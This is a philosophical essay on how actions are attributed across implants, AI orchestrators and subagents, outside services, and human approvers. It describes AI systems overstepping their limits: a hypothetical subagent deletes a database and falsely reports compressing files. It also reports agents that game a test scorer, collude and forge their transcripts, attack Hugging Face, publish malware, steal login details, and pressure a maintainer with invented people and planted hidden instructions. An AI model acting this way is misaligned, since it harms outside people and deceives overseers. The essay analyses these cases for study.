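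Now suppose the stimulation only makes Ben see a flash, which he has agreed to treat as a signal to press the key. Ben then presses it himself, at Ana's request. Both arrangements could use the same cap, decoder and key, and succeed equally often, but only in the second could Ben have refused at the last moment.

### Rehearsing, speaking and giving orders

The newest speech implants can decode some imagined speech, which spares people the effort of trying to move weak muscles. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes the participant in the Paradromics trial giving marriage advice, "Don't sweat the small stuff", without moving her lips. The trial's findings are preliminary and have not been peer-reviewed. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) reports on a short video released by another company, Neuralink, in which a man with ALS imagined saying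 "I love you" and heard a copy of his former voice say it.

Imagined speech raises a problem that attempted speech largely avoids. Paradromics points out that people rehearse and revise sentences in their heads before deciding what to say. Suppose a woman imagines telling her brother what she thinks of him, decides against it, and then hears her synthetic voice tell him. Imagining the words caused the voice to say them, but she did not intend to say them. She is like Davidson's climber, who may never have chosen to let go. A perfectly accurate decoder would not help, because the voice already said the words she imagined.

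The article on Neuralink's video says that the implant does not pick up spontaneous thoughts, because the user must make a conscious mental effort, such as imagining that he is speaking. Requiring conscious effort is not quite enough, since rehearsing a sentence silently takes conscious effort too. The system needs to detect the intention to say something aloud. Paradromics reports distinct patterns of brain activity for attempted and imagined speech, which might help users who attempt to speak when they want others to hear them and imagine speaking when they do not. It would not help users who imagine speaking in both cases.

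A button avoids the difficulty because the user starts speaking with a separate action, pressing it. However, people with ALS may lose the ability to press one. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that Neuralink has tried replacing the button with software for one participant. The software recognises from his brain activity when he wants to speak, and starts and stops the decoding automatically. If it starts too early, it may broadcast words he was only rehearsing, and he then has to disown them after others have heard them in his voice.

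The same participant can use decoded speech to give orders to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. A mistaken start is more serious here because the agent may act on a sentence before he can take it back. Even when the decoder works perfectly, the attribution question remains for the agent's actions, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

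## AI orchestrators and their subagents

In some systems, an AI model called an orchestrator divides a task into parts and assigns them to subagents, the model instances that carry them out. If a subagent deletes a file, the orchestrator's instruction and the subagent's action both come between the user's order and the result. The user and the orchestrator have each acted by then, so the question is how to attribute the deletion.

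### How an orchestrator delegates

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that the company built from its Claude models to answer research questions. It works in six steps:

1. The orchestrator receives a user's question and plans how to answer it. It saves the plan separately, because it may lose the beginning of a very long text.
2. It divides the question into parts.
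3. It writes instructions for each subagent, covering the objective, the form of the answer, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task.
4. It starts the subagents, typically three to five of them. Each has its own context, meaning the text that it can take into account, and each decides what to search for next in light of what it has found.
5. The subagents send back condensed findings.
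6. The orchestrator combines the findings and either finishes or starts more subagents. A separate agent then adds citations.

The instructions make the subagents' work sensitive to the orchestrator's intention. At first, Anthropic let the orchestrator write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. An orchestrator that intended to get only the history could have written the same words and received the same mixture. More detailed instructions brought the work closer to what the orchestrator intended. The work still depends only loosely on the intention, because agents can act differently on two runs with identical prompts, and Anthropic found that small changes to the orchestrator could change the subagents' behaviour unpredictably.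 Measuring the sensitivity would therefore require giving each instruction many times.

The orchestrator gets feedback from its subagents' reports, but only after they finish searching. During the search, only the subagent sees the results and uses them to choose what to search for next. In the version that Anthropic described, the orchestrator could not steer running subagents and waited for a whole set to finish before continuing. It could therefore use their reports to guide only the next round. By contrast, a patient whose neurophysiologist relays feedback can adjust a movement while making it. The orchestrator's feedback is also limited to what each subagent includes in its report.

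An orchestrator can reduce a subagent's discretion by giving more detailed instructions, but it cannot specify every search in advance, because what is worth looking for depends on what earlier searches find. Anthropic reports that a model directing subagents that ran a smaller model did 90.2 per cent better on its internal research test than the larger model alone, though the team also used far more computation. The result still suggests why a designer would accept some loss of control.

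Sensitivity, feedback and discretion show how much control the orchestrator has over the subagents' work. They are not enough to determine whether the subagents' actions count as the orchestrator's. For example, an investor buys the shares his proxy picks even if he left the choice entirely to her.

### The deleted database

Suppose a company spends $1,000 a month on data storage, and a user tells an orchestrator to cut this to $800. Compressing old files would save $220, and deleting a database of former customers would save $300. A subagent deletes the database. Whether anyone else also deleted it depends on why the subagent deleted it.

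In the first version, the orchestrator decides to delete the database and instructs the subagent to do it. The subagent deletes it, and the orchestrator also deletes it by giving the instruction, just as the manager cancels an order by instructing her clerk. It is less clear that the user deletes it, because she asked only for a lower bill and let the orchestrator decide how to lower it.

In the second version, the orchestrator passes on the target of $800, and the subagent chooses to reach it by deleting the database. The orchestrator is now in the user's earlier position. It has cut the bill through the subagent. If the authority it gave the subagent covered deletion, it has also deleted the database, though not intentionally, since it may not have known that the database existed. But permission to pursue a goal does not cover every means of achieving it. If I ask a gardener to reduce my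 water bill and he digs up the lawn, I have not dug up my lawn. An instruction to keep all the data would clearly put deletion outside the subagent's authority. Even without one, it seems doubtful that deletion was permitted, since people who want cheaper storage usually want to keep what they are storing.

Varying one agent at a time shows that the orchestrator controls roughly how far the bill falls, while the subagent controls what happens to the database. If the orchestrator had asked for a bill of $900, the subagent might still have deleted the database. If the subagent had preferred compression, the database would have survived.

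In the third version, the orchestrator tells the subagent to compress the old files, but the subagent deletes the database and reports that it has compressed the files. The deletion is the subagent's alone, and would be even without the false report, because the subagent had already exceeded its instructions when it wrote the report. If the orchestrator had told the subagent to delete the database, the deletion would be the orchestrator's too, even if the subagent falsely reported compressing the files.

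The subagent's report matters to attribution if it arrives in time to change what happens. Suppose the subagent deletes the database in ten parts and reports after each one that it has compressed some files. An accurate first report would have led the orchestrator to stop it, so the lie deprives the orchestrator of control over the other nine parts. In Anthropic's system, even an accurate report would have come too late to stop the deletion. The lie could still keep the orchestrator from restoring a backup and lead it to tell the user that her data was safe.

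A report can also be false without being a lie. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used AI agents, many with nested subagents, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the agents lying, but doubted that they would have caught it. An orchestrator that reads only summaries would have similar trouble detecting errors and lies.

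In the fourth version, the subagent has its own goal: it deletes the database to get rid of a record of its earlier mistakes. The bill falls to $700, so the orchestrator gets the saving it wanted, but the orchestrator did not delete the database, just as Stringer did not kill Mouzone. This is true even if the orchestrator had left the subagent free to delete data, because the subagent used that freedom for its own goal.

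| Why the subagent deletes the database | Whose action, if authorisation decides | Who controls the deletion, on the two-way test |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator instructed it to | Both | Mainly the orchestrator, if the subagent reliably obeys |
| It chose deletion to reach the target | Both, if its authority covered deletion | The subagent |
| It was supposed to compress files, and reports that it did | The subagent | The subagent |
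| It wants to remove a record of its mistakes | The subagent | The subagent |

On other accounts, the answer is the same in every row. If a later free and informed act always displaces an earlier one, as Hart and Honoré's principle implies, then only the subagent deletes the database, even when it is following instructions. This seems wrong for the first version, as it did for the manager and her clerk.

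For those who deny that language models are agents, no second agent comes between the user and the deletion, so we can describe her action by its effects and say that she deleted her own database. In at least the last two versions she did so by accident, much as someone might wipe a disk by running a faulty program. This view therefore counts more of the results as things the user did. Its supporters would also have to redescribe the fourth version, since a subagent without intentions cannot be trying to hide anything.

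### One agent or several?

These verdicts assume that the orchestrator and the subagent are two agents. If they are one, the chain between them is not heteromesial. The orchestrator would be like the patient who raises her left arm by working a stimulator with her right hand.

The best reason for counting an orchestrator and its subagent as one agent is that they may be copies of the same model, with identical weights (parameters). That reason does not apply to Anthropic's test, in which the orchestrator and the subagents were different models. Even if two instances have identical weights, it follows only that they would respond alike to the same text. Identical twins might also respond alike to many things, but one twin's promise does not bind the other.

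The philosopher David Chalmers has considered several things that might be the individual when someone talks to a language model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out his candidates and the objections to them:

| Candidate | What it is | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The abstract function that the architecture and weights define | It does not change during a conversation, as an instance does |
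| Physical instance | The model running on particular hardware | Several machines may handle one conversation, and one machine may handle several at once |
| Virtual instance | One model's part in a conversation, whatever the hardware | A conversation that switches between models would contain several minds |
| Thread | A series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the last | Chalmers's own proposal |

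On the thread view, an orchestrator and its subagent are probably two individuals, because the subagent starts with a new context containing its instructions while the orchestrator continues with its own. The case is less clear if the orchestrator passes on its whole conversation, since the subagent then begins where the orchestrator left off. If both continue from there, one thread has become two. However, Chalmers is looking for something that might have a mind, and the best way to count minds may not be the best way to count agents.

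Lawyers will need to count agents too. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a household's internet connection. The copies work with other companies' models, and one of the AI systems connects the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. It is unclear whether the user has dealt with one Claude or eighteen. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes "thin" identification, which links what an AI system does to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which picks out lasting AI agents with coherent goals of their own. Thick identification is needed because the paper wants the law to deter AI agents directly, which works only if penalties fall on the right agent.

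Whether the orchestrator and the subagent are one agent depends more on how well they are integrated than on whether they share a goal. If we count by goals, they look like one agent while both are trying to cut the bill, and like two once the subagent is trying to hide its mistakes. But sharing a goal is not enough to make one agent, since Stringer and Omar both wanted Mouzone dead and were still two people. Parts are well integrated when what one learns or decides affects what the others do. By this standard Anthropic's system was only loosely integrated, since the orchestrator could not correct a running subagent and the subagents could not coordinate.

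The third version of the deletion is also a reason to doubt that the instances are a single agent. A single agent would have to tell itself to compress some files, delete a database instead, and then deceive itself with a false report. It is much simpler to say that one agent misled another, even though people do deceive themselves. Two instances seem to be two agents if each can act on a decision that conflicts with the other's before anything resolves the conflict. Instances can be more or less integrated, so some cases will have no definite answer.

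The number of agents in the system matters little to the user, who can find out whether it did what she authorised without counting them. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal solution of this kind, an "algorithmic corporation" that humans own and AI systems run. Its managing AI could give subordinates limited digital permissions, and an act would count as the corporation's only if it carried the corporation's certificate. This would help identify a responsible owner, but the certificate would not show why a subagent acted. If a subagent used a valid permission to delete the database and hide its mistakes, the deletion would still count as the corporation's act, although nobody else in it had wanted this.

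### Tracing a failure to one agent

When a team of AI agents fails, its developers want to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects 184 failures by 127 such teams to answer questions that required web searches or work with files. Three experts read the logs and marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own answers. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

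Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. To apply this definition, one leaves the earlier steps unchanged, replaces the mistaken step with a correct one, and makes the later steps correct too. If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure. Read literally, the definition favours early mistakes, because correcting an early step also removes any unrelated mistakes that other agents made later.

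The researchers then asked language models to find the responsible agent and step. Showing GPT-4o the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. Showing it one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but average accuracy was only 14.2 per cent. Random guesses would have scored about 21 per cent for agents and 12 per cent for steps on the same averages, so the best results were well above chance for agents but only slightly above it for steps. On the longest logs, all the methods came close to zero for steps. They were better at showing patterns across many failures. For one team, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault.

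Later methods have improved on this. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports identifying the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the right step in 50.0 per cent. Its method removes irrelevant detail from the log but keeps track of which agent called which. Even so, in at least 22 per cent of cases it must have identified the right agent but the wrong step. For example, it might attribute the failure to the subagent's careless search when the subagent's real mistake was deleting the database. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which tracks how errors spread, identified steps more accurately than the methods it was compared with on Zhang and colleagues' data. But it identified agents less accurately on some of the longer logs, perhaps because it relies on particular patterns and misses failures that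 do not fit them.

There may not always be a single right answer about which step caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 289 failures. Three experts independently judged every step, explained what was wrong with it, and described what the agent should have done. They disagreed about which steps had caused the failure in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web before writing any code, while another might think it could start with the code.

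According to In and colleagues, language models had seemed so poor at the task largely because earlier tests accepted only one answer. When asked several times, the models gave a range of answers that corresponded to different experts' views. Part of this improvement may come from an easier test, since a model that gives several answers has more chances to match one of several experts. But the models' reasons also resembled the experts', which is less likely to happen by chance.

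In the second version of the deletion, reasonable people could disagree about which agent was at fault. The orchestrator wrote an open-ended instruction, and some steps later the subagent deleted the database. Correcting either step would have saved the database. If the instruction was a mistake, the orchestrator is at fault under the rule of choosing the earliest decisive error. But if an orchestrator may expect a competent subagent to know better than to delete the database, the instruction was not a mistake, and the subagent is at fault. Reading the log cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about what guidance the orchestrator owed the subagent.

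One way to avoid such disputes is to cause the failures deliberately. *BLADE* (2026) used a set of tests that includes errors researchers had inserted at known places in the logs. Knowing where an error was inserted shows where the trouble started, but not whether another agent should have noticed and corrected it.

Finding the cause of a failure is also different from finding out who performed an action. An accurate log is enough to show that the subagent ran the command to delete the database. The experts disagree about why things went wrong and who should have acted differently. An orchestrator can be at fault for a careless instruction without having deleted anything, just as Lamar the bodyguard was at fault for a killing he did not commit.

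### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, many AI agents took part in an attack that no human had assigned to them. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts and messages. Two of them work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one works at Redwood Research. OpenAI set the scope of their investigation and could redact confidential information. OpenAI's own investigation was still under way at the time.

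OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a particular program through a specified weakness, and OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. The designers of the test estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into in the specified way. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave messages for one another, and set up a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to some of its private data.

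The agents did so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would reject any answer that an agent had not reached by using the specified weakness. They called such a scorer "causal". In effect, they expected it to require success to come about in the right way, as causal theorists do for action. OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

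OpenAI gave the agents their original goal, but it did not attack Hugging Face through them. Its instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. So they were not acting for OpenAI when they broke in, though OpenAI may still be responsible for failing to prevent the break-in. The case combines two versions of the deletion. The agents were pursuing their assigned goal, a passing score, by a means their instructions ruled out. Some also wanted to help the other agents on the board, which nobody had asked them to do.

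Some agents did receive assignments, but from other agents. One agent that joined the board on 9 July sent hundreds of assignments for various cheating projects. Later, others coordinated the attack and divided the work among the participants. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons 100 participants gave for joining during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the results carefully. By this classification, 97 participants wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 21 wanted to help the others, and only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour.

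The coordinators had no authority from OpenAI, but someone can act through others without lawful authority, as Stalin did if he killed Trotsky. So when a participant carried out a coordinator's plan because the coordinator had assigned it, we can attribute that part of the attack to both of them. This does not make the whole attack the coordinators' action, because most participants in the sample apparently had reasons for joining that did not depend on an assignment. One agent described its reasoning as "task impossible, peers doing it".

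The agents could also refuse. One recognised that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, asked the board for permission, and gave up the idea when a third agent objected. These agents had discretion, so those who joined the attack were not merely passing on someone else's decision. But one agent's refusal did not stop the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined it.

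This also makes it hard to apply Zhang and colleagues' definition. One agent started the message board by asking for help with its impossible task, but preventing that request might not have prevented the attack, because other agents had been using a different board for about five hours by then and might well have gathered there instead. Correcting one participant's decision to join would not have prevented the attack either. When many agents do roughly the same thing, there may be no decisive error among the hundreds of wrong actions.

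About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of a single OpenAI model. If all instances of a model were one agent, that agent would have both attacked Hugging Face and refused to. More plausibly, they were several agents with similar dispositions. They also treated one another as distinct. When an agent arrived with the same task as the founder of the board, it chose a name to distinguish itself, and the founder sent it notes so that it could continue the work. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began to publish cryptographic keys, which let others check who had written a message.

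None of this is conclusive, since a model trained on human writing might talk about its "peers" even if it had none. The agents were also closely integrated in some ways. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to run experiments for the others. They often understood messages too terse for an outsider to make much sense of, perhaps because they were copies of the same model doing similar work. But they also overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to wait. On balance, they look more like a close-knit group than a single agent.

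The incident also shows that a log can be inaccurate. Some agents found a way to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another, hoping to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. They found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler ones. If the subagent that deleted the database could do the same, both its report and the log might show that it had only compressed some files, and the orchestrator would have to check whether the database was still there.

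## Outside services and people who complete an AI system's plan

An AI system often needs an outsider to complete its plan. For example, a courier company may have to accept a parcel, or a volunteer maintainer may have to approve a change to a software project. Unlike subagents, these outsiders are not part of the system, and they do not work for its operator, the person or organisation running it.

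Some outsiders are services that execute any valid request. A courier's website, for example, accepts any complete order, whatever the customer's reasons. Other outsiders are people, some of whom do not know what they are helping to bring about, often because the system has deceived them, while others understand the plan and choose to help. When a service or a deceived person completes the plan, the result is normally something the AI system did, since nobody else has decided to bring it about. Cases in which the person understands the plan are harder to classify.

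### Returning a vase

A woman has borrowed her aunt's vase without asking. She tells an AI agent to get it back to the aunt's house by Friday, and the agent books a delivery on a courier's website. The website accepts the booking automatically, and the vase arrives on Thursday. The agent has both booked the delivery and returned the vase. The courier company decided long ago to accept all valid orders, so nobody had to decide whether to accept this one. A driver carried the vase, but he did so because his job is to deliver what customers book.

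Now suppose the website is down and a clerk takes the order by email. He assumes the vase is a birthday present. He intentionally books a delivery, but he does not intentionally help return anything. The agent has still returned the vase. This is true whether the clerk misread the email or the agent lied to him, although a lie would be a reason to blame the agent.

In another version, every van is full until Monday. The agent explains why the vase must be back by Friday, and the clerk sympathises and fits it into Thursday's round. He knew what he was doing and could have refused, but he did it for the customer, so he and the agent both returned the vase. A free and informed choice therefore doesn't always stop an earlier agent from counting as having done the action. Unlike the manager with her clerk, the agent had no authority over this clerk. Accepting a request can apparently have the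 same effect as being under someone's authority, because the clerk then does his work to carry out the customer's plan.

However, someone can understand the agent's plan and bring about its result without that result counting as the agent's action. Suppose the agent asks only for a price and mentions whose vase it is. The clerk, an old friend of the aunt, is appalled, drives over to demand the vase, and returns it to her himself. It is home by Friday, as the agent intended, but the agent did not return it. The clerk was acting for the aunt, so his relation to the agent is like Omar's to Stringer.

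Whenever the agent returned the vase, the woman returned it too, because the agent was acting for her. People who deny that AI systems are agents would say that she alone returned it, using the software as a tool. They would still have to distinguish the clerk who helped from the clerk who took over.

### Software that ran on other people's machines

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left a connection open.

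In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company. It found instructions for staff to install software that did not exist. It wrote harmful software and published it under the missing software's name in a public registry, expecting the company's computers to install it. The harmful software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, none of which was the intended target.

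The registry resembles the courier's website. It published what the model submitted, and its automatic security checks removed the software only later, so the model published the software. It is less clear that the model ran it on the 15 systems. In September, Anthropic said it believed that they all belonged to security vendors, which install new software in isolated environments to check whether it is harmful. The vendors' machines ran the software automatically, but they did so to help the vendors catch harmful software, not to fulfil a request from its publisher.

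When a customs officer opens a suspicious parcel and it sprays dye on his hands, the officer has opened the parcel, but the sender has dyed the officer's hands, because the officer didn't choose that. Similarly, the vendors ran the software for their own reasons, but running it exposed one vendor's login details, which nobody there had chosen to reveal. The model took those details and used them to get into the vendor's live database, without anyone having to decide to let it in.

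The model did several things to a company it had not known about when it published the software, but it did not achieve its goal. It was still preparing another harmful package when its time ran out.

### The maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people or organisations over the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted.

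In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project. According to an illustrated incident summary that the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog, the agent seemed to have mistaken the project for part of its task. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but he refused.

The agent did some things without his cooperation. It submitted the code, since anyone may propose a change. It also lied to him, since a lie does not have to be believed. It tried to deceive him about the code and to add the code to the project, but did neither.

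The agent would have added the code if the project had automatically accepted every change that passed certain tests, or if the maintainer had believed the invented people and approved the code. If he had seen that the code was harmful and approved it as a favour to them, he and the agent would both have added it. If he had approved it because of a grudge against the project's users, only he would have added it, although the agent had given him the means.

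The agent could have behaved identically in all these cases until the maintainer decided. His decision therefore partly determined what the agent did, but not what it tried to do. This is a good reason to judge a system's safety by its attempts as well as its results, especially since AISI warned that in several cases only human vigilance had made the difference between failure and success.

The agent did have one partial success. A member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment, according to the summary that Willison describes. Like the customs officer, this person acted on suspicion. They were neither fooled by the agent nor trying to help it.

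The agent also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools to follow. If a tool had followed them, the agent would have attacked the tool's owner, though people would disagree about whether it had deceived another agent or misused a piece of software.

### If the system thought it was in a simulation

A trainee pilot who believes she is in a flight simulator steers into a hill to see what will happen, but her controls are steering a real aircraft with nobody on board. She has crashed the aircraft, though not intentionally. Similarly, Mythos 5 took a real company's login details even if it believed that the registry and the vendors were simulated. That belief might excuse Mythos 5, but it would not make the theft someone else's action.

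A failed attempt is different, because nobody tries to do something unintentionally. If a controller takes over the aircraft in time, the pilot has neither crashed a real aircraft nor tried to. Similarly, if the agent in AISI's exercise believed the maintainer was simulated, it tried to get its code approved but did not try to deceive a real person. The belief would matter more to how we describe AISI's case than Anthropic's, where the model had already done real damage.

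A system can also be wrong about what it has permission to do. In another incident that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but took it to be part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

| What the system believes about its target | If it gets in | If someone stops it |
|---|---|---|
| It is simulated | It broke into a real system, but not intentionally | It did not try to break into a real system |
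| It may be real, but that is no reason to stop | It recklessly broke into a real system | It tried to get in, whether or not the system was real |
| It is real and part of the exercise | It intentionally got into a real system, wrongly thinking it had permission | It tried to get into a real system, wrongly thinking it had permission |

In July, Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the first of these groups because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. Researchers showed other instances of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident piece by piece, and those instances classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

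The researchers also replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the software. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model took harmful steps in about 45 per cent of replays either way. It abandoned its original route in every replay only when they told it outright that it was dealing with the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22 per cent of replays.

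If the model had gone ahead because it believed nobody real was involved, it should have become more hesitant as that belief weakened. Instead it resembled a hunter who fires at a rustling hedge and stops only when someone shouts that a person is behind it. At one point in a replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent. This looks more like recklessness than an innocent mistake.

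The evidence about the agent that pressed the maintainer is similar. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's exercise and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic edited the model's notes to warn it before the attack began, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, even explicit evidence that the developers were real made it stop in only 5 per cent of replays. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI found no fall in the attack rate when it edited a summary of the model's work to say that the target was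 a real person unconnected with the test.

These experiments cannot fully establish what the agent believed in the original exercise, because the people in a recreation really are simulated, and a model that suspects this is correct. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model's stated reasons for believing the people were simulated were invalid, and they recommend taking such attacks seriously even when the model writes that nobody is real.

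### What the operators answer for

An operator's responsibility does not depend on whether it carried out the attack. If Anthropic had known about the open connection and wanted the three organisations attacked, telling the models that everything was simulated would have been like the manager's lie about the key, and Anthropic would have attacked the organisations through its models. Anthropic did not attack them, because it did not know the connection was open. But it could have checked the connection and watched the tests as they ran. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

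AISI, by contrast, had opened the internet connection on purpose. It had also switched off filters that block dangerous behaviour and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled what happened, but points out that agents sometimes went beyond the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

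AISI, which set up the exercise, would be mainly at fault if the agent had made a reasonable mistake about whether the maintainer was real. If the agent reasoned badly because it was determined to finish its task, Anthropic, which trained the model, shares the responsibility.

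## Human approval of what an AI system proposes

Many AI systems form a plan, ask a person to approve it, and carry it out once the person agrees. This reverses the roles in Peacocke's case, where a person formed the intention and a second agent decided whether to carry it out.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose coding agents can run at three levels. At "assist", the agent suggests changes and the user makes them herself. At "approve", it makes changes inside her project folders without asking, but needs her consent for changes elsewhere and for every job it submits. At "autopilot", it never asks, and she has delegated the changes to it. It is harder to say what she does when she clicks "yes" at the "approve" level.

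### Who acts when a person approves?

Suppose an AI system keeps a theatre's accounts and proposes to pay a carpenter £400. Nadia, the bookkeeper, clicks "approve", and the system sends the money. One could say that Nadia paid the carpenter and the system was her tool, that the system paid him and Nadia only removed a barrier, or that both of them paid him.

One argument for saying that Nadia paid him is that she is like a director who signs a contract drafted by a lawyer. The lawyer worked out every clause, but the director makes the contract. Similarly, Nadia has the authority to spend the theatre's money, and the proposal has no effect until she uses that authority. The payment need not have been her idea, since people often do what someone else has suggested.

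The barrier description is supported by the fact that some people who approve things clearly do not do them. A planning officer who approves a householder's extension has not built it, though the householder could not have gone ahead without his approval. He checks the plan against the rules but does not adopt it as his own. The two-way test also gives this description some support. Whom the theatre pays and how much depend on what the system proposes, and Nadia can only let the payment through or stop it, like the helper in Magill's case who controls a switch.

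However, the claim that Nadia *only* removed a barrier assumes that an agent behind it then acted. A guard who unlocks a door for a burglar has not stolen the silver, but a lock-keeper who opens a sluice has flooded the field, even though the water caused the damage. Anyone who denies that AI systems are agents should therefore compare Nadia to the lock-keeper and say that she paid the carpenter.

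If the system is an agent, Nadia and the system may both have paid him, as two people do when a cheque needs two signatures. The case of the clerk who made room for the vase in Thursday's round is similar, because he and the agent both returned it. Nadia and the system don't need to share an intention for both to have paid him.

The right description depends partly on why the person's approval is needed. Nadia approves payments because the accounts are her job and the system works for her, so she is more like the director than the planning officer. She paid the carpenter, and the system paid him too if it is an agent. An auditor who checked each payment for fraud might click an identical button, but he would only be permitting the payment.

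A director who signs a contract without reading it is usually still bound by it. In the same way, Nadia has paid the carpenter even if she clicked without looking. So an approver can have done something even though she had hardly any control over it.

### The coasting driver

Someone can also have control while doing very little. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill, moved only by gravity. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that the car is still under the driver's guidance, whatever set it in motion, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so fairly effectively (quoted in Di Nucci, *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, 2013).

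An approver who accepts every proposal for a week may still have been in control all week, if every proposal was sound and she would have refused a bad one.

Frankfurt meant the example to show that guidance does not depend on what causes a movement. Alfred Mele objected that a driver who is satisfied with how his car is moving must have some desire or intention about its movement, which we would naturally treat as a cause of his coasting. Di Nucci replied that we can, but need not, credit the driver with an intention to coast. He may intend only to get home, and leave the controls alone because coasting is taking him there. Similarly, Nadia may intend only to keep the accounts in order, and have no particular intention about the carpenter.

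This reply seems right about the intention to coast. But Di Nucci allows that the driver may need an intention to get home in order to intervene, so a causal theorist could say that being ready to intervene partly consists in having an intention that would cause one to brake. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) also argues that the existing versions of the guidance theory, which do without psychological causes, are problematic.

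A more serious difficulty for approvers is that gravity, unlike another agent, has no plan. Suppose a driving instructor with her own brake pedal watches a learner drive down the same hill. Her readiness and ability to intervene give her some control over where the car goes and make her partly responsible if it hits something, but they do not make the driving hers. If AI systems are agents, then Nadia's authority over the accounts has to explain why she counts as paying the carpenter, because her readiness to refuse cannot explain it by itself.

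### What readiness requires

A person who approves an AI system's proposal needs to understand what will happen, have time to consider it and be able to stop it. Similarly, a driver is not ready to intervene if fog hides the road, if the bend is too close for him to react, or if his brakes have failed.

Understanding is difficult because approvers often see little of what an agent does. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others for *Let the Agent Do It?*. In the survey, 73 per cent said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 63 per cent doubted that agents always did what they claimed. One interviewee said it was impossible to perceive what the subagents were really doing.

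Agents ask for approval so often that people have little time to consider each request. Another interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in samples abandoned a correct judgement for an AI system's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

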